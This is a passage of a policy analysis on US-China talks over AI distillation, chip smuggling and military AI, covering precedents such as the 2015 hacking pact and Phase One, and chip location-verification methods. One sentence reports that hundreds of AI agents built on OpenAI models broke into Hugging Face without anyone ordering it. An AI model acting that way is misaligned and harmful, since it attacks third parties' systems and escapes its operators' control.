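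The two governments were closer in Chengdu than the exchange first suggests. Washington, like Beijing, regards distillation as a normal technique, and Beijing accepted, at least in words, that some ways of collecting a model's output could be theft. They still disagree about which ways. The American companies' clearest grievances are fake accounts and broken terms of use, which a Chinese regulator could call matters of fraud or contract rather than intellectual property.

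Washington could have tested the Chinese offer by handing over the evidence against one company and asking Chinese regulators to investigate, but there is no public sign that it did. The next major American step was the September advisory, in which the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies. The advisory warned other governments and American companies, but it may also have made it harder for a Chinese regulator to act without appearing to take orders from Washington.

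### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected the AI dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but it took about eighteen. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that by early September Washington wanted to raise distillation there. One of her sources said the United States also wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks. It had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, was privately sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals.

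AI shared the agenda with trade when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, although Chen's sources had described talks devoted exclusively to AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, is almost entirely about trade despite its headline. It gives AI one sentence at the end, which doesn't say what the two sides discussed. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent spoke of a "very successful engagement" on trade and AI, and said the officials had talked about setting up a formal dialogue. Neither account shows whether the Americans raised distillation as planned.

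Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published the result on AI in nearly identical words. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its AI passage next to the Chinese version. Both versions announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

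The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. The Americans promise the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". According to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The governments could easily publish different accounts of what they had agreed about a term as contested as "unauthorised distillation" too.

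Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists all the results that China recognised. Neither the eight items nor the AI passage in the American text mentions distillation, chip smuggling or military fine-tuning. The sixth item records joint police work on drugs and the chemicals used to make them, which led to the arrest of dozens of suspects in the two countries. Washington and Beijing can evidently include cooperation against smugglers in a summit text, but they did not do so for chips.

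The incident channel is the most practical result so far. In July, hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without anyone ordering the attack. If something similar happened to a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate American operation. A quick warning through the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Reuters before the summit that such a channel would be an important starting point even if other results were limited.

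The channel may not exist yet. On 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. News reports have prematurely compared it to a nuclear hotline.

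Even a working channel would do little to address the American complaints. As Bessent describes it, each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. The published wording doesn't oblige Beijing to answer complaints about Chinese conduct, such as an American company's discovery of thousands of fraudulent Chinese accounts. "Incident" is vague enough that Washington could try to report a distillation campaign through the channel. Beijing could then report American companies for distilling Chinese models, which its Commerce Ministry has already accused them of doing.

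### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its latest chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that in their opening remarks Xi spoke of managing differences and Trump talked about Iran, trade and American farmers. The dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

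The result on AI emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

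The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the others might apply only to something as large as a missile campaign. "Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima, because an officer who spends a few seconds approving a computer's list of targets is involved. Bessent's remarks are the only public record of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell which version Xi accepted. Under any version, the PLA could fine-tune an American model and use it, as long as a person took part in the decision.

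On chips, Bessent described measures the United States had taken alone. He said the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that Washington had curtailed remote access. He didn't claim that China had agreed to act against smugglers. In the reported parts of the interview, he also didn't mention a session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had promised one for November.

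### Who negotiates, and why progress is slow

Both governments have moved the AI talks from diplomats to economic officials since Geneva. Bessent leads for the United States because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations he was already running. Vice-Premier He oversees finance and trade with the United States. Chen's sources said Beijing might instead choose Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy and sits on the Communist Party's top committee. Trade negotiators are well placed to offer tariff relief in return for restraint on AI, but neither Bessent nor He runs the agencies that would have to enforce a deal on the three practices.

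In both countries, the officials who understand frontier models best have little power, and more powerful officials lack that expertise. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap." The American government's main experts work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests the leading companies' models under voluntary arrangements and can only make recommendations. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new director four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its test results.

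The NSA has much more influence and helped write the distillation advisory, but Asia Society doubts that it makes sense to include an intelligence agency in the first rounds of a dialogue. That leaves the Treasury's small team to coordinate with agencies that know far more about AI. The complaint about distillation has therefore passed from one department to another. In April the State Department told its diplomats to raise it, in July Commerce officials raised it, and by September it was on the agenda for Bessent's talks.

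A deal on distillation would have to involve China's Cyberspace Administration, which approves generative AI services for public use and could presumably ask developers where their training data came from. It would also conflict with existing policy. In January, eight Chinese agencies issued a plan for AI in manufacturing that included support for distillation, according to AsiaOne. The Ministry of Commerce and the Foreign Ministry can take part in talks, but Asia Society notes that they have no authority to align the military, security and planning bodies. The PLA answers to a commission that Xi chairs, so he is probably the only person who can make a promise about military AI. That may be why both understandings on weapons came from meetings between presidents.

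The two countries' technical bodies don't match either. CAISI is a government agency, whereas its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes. The association doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. One of the institutes with real testing ability, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for American officials.

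Each government is also divided over what it wants. Lizzi Lee, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes a split in Beijing over Nvidia's H200. Chinese AI companies want the computing power, while security officials want American chips to be at most a short-term bridge to domestic ones. In Washington, Bessent aired differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down after Shenzhen. A Chinese negotiator who offered help against smuggling in return for legal chip sales couldn't be sure that his own government wanted the chips or that the United States would keep selling them.

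Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and argues that the two presidents' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless capable agencies back it. That explains why the details are slow, but not why the agreements omit the three practices altogether. Aircraft and soya bean purchases also involve many agencies, yet the presidents agreed on quantities. On AI, Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His government is poorly placed to demand limits on Chinese companies while it resists limits on its own.

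### What is left for Miami

In July, sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had cut back the formal agenda of December's Group of 20 summit in Miami and saw the summit as a good backdrop for another meeting between Trump and Xi. Trade has the most pressing deadlines. The presidents have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

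As of early December, neither government had shown any sign of planning to include distillation, smuggling or military fine-tuning in any text agreed in Miami. Washington could add one of them to the truce negotiations, but it would then have to decide how much of a trade deal to risk for a Chinese promise on AI.

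## Has China kept earlier promises of this kind?

China's record on similar promises gives some indication of whether it would keep one on AI. In the closest precedent, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for the benefit of its own industry. The trade deals of 2020 and 2025 are less similar, but they include quantities that outsiders can check. China has kept some of these promises and fallen well short on others. It may have kept the hacking promise for about two years, though even that is disputed.

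### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The agreement followed more than a year of American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, US Steel and other companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that allowed sanctions on people and companies behind serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals who had profited from such theft. The officials had not yet decided whether to impose the sanctions. Goldsmith (2015) criticised the government for hesitating in public in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*.

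The threat of sanctions was still credible enough that Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to negotiate. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first Washington summit, according to *A New Old Threat*, a paper Segal and Laskai wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2018. After an all-night meeting, the two sides reported "substantial agreement" and the United States put the sanctions on hold, according to Fortune (2015).

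The presidents announced the agreement on 25 September 2015. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Each side also agreed to answer the other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, and the two governments would use a hotline for disputes about the requests.

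Hacking for national security remained acceptable under this wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* observed that China appeared to be accepting the American distinction between such spying and theft for business for the first time. But a hacker's intent and a government's knowledge are both hard to prove. According to the Obama administration's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi told Obama that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of each of China's 1.3 billion people. The same problem would arise with distillation. In September 2026 the American agencies judged that six Chinese companies had probably acted with Beijing's awareness, but a government can be aware of an activity without supporting it.

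A less noticed item on the 2015 list is closer to the current dispute. Both countries affirmed that states should not knowingly support the misappropriation of intellectual property for competitive advantage, whether or not hacking is involved. They added that companies should not use "illegal methods" to profit from technology. Washington could cite this passage against distillation through fraudulent accounts. Beijing could reply that distillation isn't illegal, and that "should not" is weaker than the "will" in the hacking pledge.

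### Did the hacking fall?

The main evidence comes from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its clients. *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked 72 groups that FireEye suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese state interests. It counted each successful remote entry into a victim's network, using FireEye's investigations, the customer networks FireEye monitored and data from its security products. It found 262 such intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States.

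The number active in a given month fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to Segal and Laskai. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), a Reuters report, put the fall at 90 per cent in two years and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was abiding by the pledge. Both figures begin well before the agreement, so neither measures its effect. FireEye dated the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced the agreement. It saw another drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that Beijing might have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

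American pressure could still have caused the decline despite its early start, since the United States indicted the five officers in May 2014, just as the decline began. FireEye thought the indictments and the threat of sanctions might have made Beijing reconsider, but it gave equal prominence to public exposure of Chinese hacking and to Xi's military reforms. Xi was centralising the PLA's cyber units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends, which would have included soldiers hacking on the side. These changes overlapped so closely that their effects can't be separated using counts of intrusions.

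Some of the fall may also have been an illusion. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected:

$$\text{intrusions counted} = \text{actual intrusions} \times \text{share detected}$$

FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions could have fallen faster than the intrusions themselves if the hackers also became harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese groups had 100 intrusions under way and FireEye detected 60 per cent of them. If the groups later ran 50 and FireEye detected only 20 per cent, its count would fall from 60 to 10, a drop of 83 per cent, although intrusions had fallen by only 50 per cent. Segal and Laskai think something like this may have happened, because Beijing was moving the work from easily detected PLA units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Anthropic's estimate of how far it has reduced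 distillation has the same weakness.

Hacking of companies did not stop altogether. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them entered the networks of four firms in the semiconductor business, though FireEye saw no data leave. Another group gathered files about navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them out of the network. Navigation software has military and commercial uses, so FireEye couldn't tell whether taking it would break the agreement without knowing who used it afterwards.

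### When the theft resumed

In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, which makes satellite-positioning equipment. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in remarks carried by the South China Morning Post that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. If he was right, China broke the promise but still stole less than before.

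The United States made its formal accusation in December 2018, when prosecutors charged alleged members of the hacking group APT10. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said their activity violated China's 2015 commitment, and the Justice Department counted three recent cases involving crimes on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. The hacking campaign had reached companies in at least 12 countries. Beijing accused Washington of "fabricating facts", according to Xu Klein in *China accused by US and allies of 'massive hacking campaign'*.

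Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to give up commercial espionage, and may have won diplomatic credit for a reorganisation it had already planned. Or it may have kept the promise while relations were good, then lost interest once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese companies from American markets. The second explanation fits the timing of the APT10 accusation, but it fits the Boyusec case less well. Prosecutors said one of the men stole Trimble's files in January 2016, four months after the agreement and two years before the tariffs. But they did not allege that the Chinese government had ordered the theft, so the case doesn't prove that Beijing broke its promise.

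The threat of sanctions almost certainly produced the promise, and it probably contributed to a real but temporary fall in hacking. The threat worked well in September 2015 because it was specific, Washington could carry it out within days, and Xi had a state visit to protect. Those conditions did not last. Obama said he would watch whether China kept its word, and he retained the power to impose sanctions, but when the theft resumed, Washington mainly indicted people it had little chance of arresting. By 2018 Chinese exporters also faced American tariffs whether or not the hacking continued, so Beijing had less to lose by breaking the promise.

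### The Phase One deal of January 2020

Trump's first trade war with China led to the Phase One agreement, signed on 15 January 2020. Its intellectual property chapter required changes to Chinese law. China had to treat electronic intrusion as a way of stealing trade secrets and make the accused party disprove a well-supported claim of theft. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that a victim had suffered large losses before opening a criminal case. Drug companies would get stronger patent protection.

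China made most of the legal changes it promised. It had amended its unfair-competition law to cover the first two points in April 2019, before it signed the deal, and it revised its patent, copyright and criminal laws in 2020. As in 2015, part of the promise matched what Beijing was already doing. Chinese companies that own patents and trade secrets also benefit from these laws. It is much harder to establish whether courts and police apply them fairly to foreigners, and in October 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into whether China had carried out its Phase One commitments. The trade-secret rules might not help against distillation, because the answers a company sells to its customers are not obviously secret.

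China also promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at its 2017 rate, for a total of about $502 billion. In 2022, Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, compared the targets with American export statistics and found that China had bought about $289 billion.

| Category | Share of the two-year target that China bought |
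|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% |
| Manufactured goods | 59% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |
| All | 58% |

Two years at the 2017 level would have come to about $302 billion, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion. There were good reasons for part of the shortfall. The pandemic stopped most travel, which had made up a large share of American services exports, and regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX. The targets were also very ambitious, because the trade war had already pushed American exports to China well below their 2017 level. Farm purchases did best, unsurprisingly, since China needed feed grain while its farmers rebuilt their pig herds after an African swine fever epidemic.

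The Phase One trade deal allowed a side with a complaint to impose a proportionate penalty of its choosing after consultations. If the other side thought the penalty was in bad faith, its only remedy was to leave the agreement. Washington never used this provision, although monthly trade data showed how far China was behind on its promised purchases.

### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after a year in which each country had threatened the other's supply of essential goods. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the American version of the terms. China would suspend the controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) that it had announced on 9 October. It would also issue general licences, each covering many shipments, for exports of rare earths,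 gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

Several terms concerned chips. China would end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust and anti-dumping cases. It would also let the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, resume exporting the simple chips that carmakers need. The soybean terms were the most exact. China would buy 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the following three years.

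In return, Washington would cut a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and keep other tariff increases on hold. It would also suspend for a year its "affiliates rule", which extended export restrictions on Entity List companies to businesses in which they owned at least half. According to *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wiley, an executive order halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent. In its account of the deal, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the mutual suspensions but gave no soybean tonnage and did not mention ending the chip investigations.

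By September 2026 the Trump administration considered China's record mixed, with Bessent saying that Beijing was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm products (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, was more pessimistic and noted that soybean buying had only recently picked up. Both assessed progress towards an annual target before the year had ended.

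The main dispute is over minerals. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, quotes a senior American official as saying that China's performance had "not been up to par". The White House had described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of every control China had imposed since 2023. But China has suspended rather than repealed its October 2025 rules and a separate set of curbs on critical minerals bound for the United States, and exporters still need officials to issue the general licences. Those officials can delay exports by processing applications slowly, without openly breaking a promise.

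The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September Bessent announced that the two sides had extended it to 10 January 2027, and China's Commerce Ministry welcomed the extension, saying it created stable conditions for further talks (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). The governments formalised the extension on 9 November, when China extended its pause on rare-earth curbs by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). China's separate suspension of export restrictions on critical minerals lasts until 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

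### Beijing's complaints about Washington

Chinese officials also accuse the United States of breaking promises, and new export controls are among their main complaints. In May 2020, four months after signing Phase One, the United States cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American technology. In May 2025, a day after the two countries announced a tariff truce in Geneva, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls. Later that month, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. China's Commerce Ministry said these steps undermined the truce, while Trump said China had "totally violated" it, mainly because rare earths were arriving too slowly.

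The United States again introduced new controls soon after talks that autumn. It issued the affiliates rule on 29 September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, and China announced its rare-earth controls ten days later. On 16 November 2026, a week after the governments formalised the extension of the Busan truce, the United States announced its latest controls on chips and remote access.

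On a strict reading, few of these measures broke an agreement. The Geneva statement committed the United States to cut tariffs but did not restrict its export controls. According to the White House, the only export control Washington agreed to suspend at Busan was the affiliates rule. But Chinese negotiators evidently expected a truce to mean a general pause in new restrictions, and American officials kept adding them. An agreement on AI would need to settle whether new restrictions are allowed, since Beijing is unlikely to police its own companies in exchange for a truce that lets Washington tighten chip controls soon afterwards.

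Beijing has a better case under the 2015 outcome list, in which the United States "reiterated its commitment to encourage and facilitate" exports of commercial high technology to civilian users in China. Xi had asked for looser controls on such goods during the same visit. Yet the United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, whether civilian or military. American officials would answer that the chips also have military uses and that China deliberately mixes civilian and military research. Even if those concerns justify the controls, they don't make them consistent with the 2015 promise.

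China's distrust of American promises also affects how it keeps its own. Harding cites a July report that a deal for China to buy Boeing aircraft was "falling apart", partly because Beijing feared depending on American maintenance and parts that Washington could later restrict. He rightly points out that China itself uses such dependence against other countries, but the fear can still stop a purchase.

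### What separated the promises kept from those broken

The promises can be compared by whether they required a visible act, whether anyone could measure the result, what China gained from keeping them, and whether it faced a believable penalty for breaking them.

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Gain to China from compliance | Penalty for a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking, 2015 | Only through detected intrusions | A successful state visit | Credible at first, then weak | Less hacking, then renewed theft |
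| New intellectual-property laws, 2020 | Yes for the text, hardly for its application | Protection for Chinese inventors too | Never used | Mostly enacted |
| Extra purchases, 2020 | Yes, every month | Small, except for farm goods | Never used | 58% of the target |
| Soybeans, 2025 | Yes, every month | Animal feed and lower tariffs | Higher tariffs if the truce ends | On track, according to Bessent |
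| Rare-earth exports, 2025 | Partly | Lower tariffs, but less leverage | Higher tariffs if the truce ends | Disputed |

China missed its Phase One purchase total by more than $200 billion, even though the purchases were the easiest promise to measure. Measurement reveals a breach quickly, but someone still has to respond to it. The soybean pledge is just as easy to measure, and it has done better so far because the quantity is realistic, China can use the beans, and the truce comes up for renewal every few months. Five promises are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and the pandemic distorted one of the results.

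A Chinese promise to stop unauthorised distillation or military fine-tuning would most resemble the hacking pledge, because complying would mean stopping something done in secret. A promise on chip smuggling could include visible acts, such as seizing chips at ports and prosecuting importers. Beijing would still need a reason to do this, and seizures, unlike soybean purchases, would deprive Chinese companies of chips they badly want.

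## How could China's compliance be checked?

No trade statistics cover chip smuggling, distillation or military fine-tuning, so checking a promise about them would require inspectors, instruments or spies. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues against signing any formal pact. It says that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage limits in the 1922 naval treaty, and that outsiders can't tell a compliant research programme from a cheating one. This is nearly right about fine-tuning but too pessimistic about chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers.

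### Visits by American officials

An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as declared. BIS can't visit a Chinese data centre without arranging it first. In April 2004 the Commerce Department and MOFCOM agreed on procedures for visits, which BIS expected to give "greater confidence" that exports were reaching the intended recipients. That October the head of BIS, Kenneth Juster, said his teams had met no resistance and found no diverted goods, according to USINFO (2004), an American government news service.

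The understanding made every visit depend on MOFCOM's cooperation. Former BIS officials accused the ministry of obstructing checks for years, and by October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed one for over two years, though pandemic travel restrictions may explain part of the gap. BIS then began to penalise the companies. Under the new policy, it can move a firm from its Unverified List, which names firms it has been unable to check, to the far more damaging Entity List if 60 days pass without a completed visit. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reported that BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year.

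The new policy probably worked because it gave Chinese companies a reason to lobby their own commerce ministry, MOFCOM. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, called MOFCOM "more forthcoming" but cautioned that he had seen such changes of attitude before (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China*, 2022).

Visits became more frequent, but they were not unannounced. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes a letter in which members of Congress complained that visits need advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort by Chinese security personnel. The letter was about chipmaking machines, which are hard to move, but a company with a few weeks' notice could easily truck a roomful of servers in or out.

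BIS also has very few people to send. It posts export control officers in only seven places abroad, including the embassy in Beijing, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The 130 checks average about five every two weeks, across every kind of controlled product. The House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 H200 chips could reach Chinese companies under licence, enough for more than 50,000 servers at eight chips each.

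Even unlimited inspections in China would miss most smuggled chips, because nobody has declared a Chinese buyer or address for them. Inspectors would need to check the sites outside China that are listed in the export papers as the servers' location. Washington needs Malaysia's or Thailand's consent for those inspections, but not China's.

Such inspections can fail too, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check in advance the names of everyone they will meet, make sure the equipment works, and electronically verify the identity of a sample of chips. Inspectors also need to know what a site should contain. BIS's records show what exporters have shipped over time, but most buyers don't have to keep a log of what they still hold.

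Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking a buyer to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If a share $f$ of the buyer's chips is missing and officials ask for $n$ of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is about

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If inspectors asked to see 20 randomly chosen chips, they would have a 99 per cent chance of catching a buyer who had diverted a fifth of its stock. If the buyer had diverted only one chip in a hundred, the chance would be 18 per cent. The method would therefore detect bulk smuggling reliably but usually miss small diversions. The Bureau of Industry and Security would first need a registry of who owns each chip, and embassy staff would have to learn to recognise fakes.

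American authorities can also track chip shipments without anyone's consent. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that U.S. authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to end up in China. A tracker can reveal a whole smuggling route, but only for shipments officials already suspect.

### Locating a chip by timing its answers

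Location verification uses technical methods to confirm roughly where a chip is after its sale. GPS is poorly suited to this because satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* instead recommends measuring signal delay, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal can travel faster than light.

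The chip holds a secret key of its own. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature proves which chip answered, and the fresh random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The landmark then stops the clock. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

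$$D = 200 \times \frac{t}{2}$$

where $t$ is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A cautious regulator would replace 200 with 300, the speed of light in empty space, in case the owner uses radio links instead of fibre.

Suppose a chip's papers list its location as Johor, and the landmark is in neighbouring Singapore. The southern Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

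| Round-trip time | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance by any means | Does this rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | Yes |
| 16 ms | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | Only if the signal used fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is in China, because detours and congestion can also delay internet traffic. IAPS tried the cautious limit on real network delays and thought that chips that were where their owners said might fail it more than half the time. A regulator can add landmarks close to the big data centres or accept slower answers. Accepting slower answers could let a smuggled chip pass, because a smuggler can lease a private fibre line that is faster than the public internet.

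The method is weakest near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China. That distance adds at most 2 milliseconds to the round trip, which ordinary network noise could easily hide. At IAPS's rough prices, a 200-kilometre private line would cost $12,000 to $190,000 a month, which the owner of a large cluster could afford. An adversary who took over a landmark could falsify the timings directly.

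Chips can't respond to timed signals while they are switched off in a crate or a warehouse, and a smuggler can keep them from responding at all once they reach China. A missing response is a useful clue only if somebody is responsible for noticing it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* therefore proposes that a single body keep track of where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales. CSET judges that timed signals, backed by physical inspections, would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "high", which is closer to CSET's view than it sounds, because they count a check as effective if it makes evasion costly, even when a determined smuggler can still beat it.

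Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, far less than the smuggled servers in the Super Micro case were worth.

A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with Chinese ties. To check remote access, an auditor would have to examine how much computing power each data centre supplies and to whom. Nobody yet does such audits to enforce export controls, and they would require the cooperation of the data centre's owner and probably of the host government.

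### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Negotiators included it in the annual defence bill text they released on 8 December, but both chambers still have to vote on the defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

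The committee's version does not guarantee timed signals, because Commerce could instead accept site inspections or a company's own statement that it still has its chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, identifies a real weakness in that version, which asks only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who can predict the date of an inspection can prepare for it, as Company-1 did. The committee also gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, instead of the original bill's 180 days.

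Industry groups have fought the bill. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. However, Nvidia was already building the technology, which supports what he says.

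In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional program for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026, it made the program compulsory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States, as reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The software runs on the customer's servers, reports which chips are there, and combines this with communication delays to estimate the chips' location. It covers more than 100,000 chips.

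This is the first large-scale use of location verification against smuggling, and it targets young cloud companies like those that have supplied Chinese developers from Southeast Asia. But the rule might not cover a buyer like Company-1, which claimed to want servers for its own use. Nvidia also loses sales if its own software shows that a big customer is a front. CSET's proposal would avoid this conflict of interest by having a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks.

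### Is location verification a back door?

Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the bill had added to their concern. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors.

A timed signal doesn't let anyone shut a chip down or read the data on it. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, claims the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the passage it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence (a feature that stops a chip working outside an approved area). It doesn't stop a company from adding one.

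Beijing's worry about later uses also has some basis. IAPS's paper on location verification suggests that regulators might one day disable or slow chips that turn up in the wrong country. A Chinese official who reads it could reasonably conclude that location reporting is a first step towards controlling the chips remotely.

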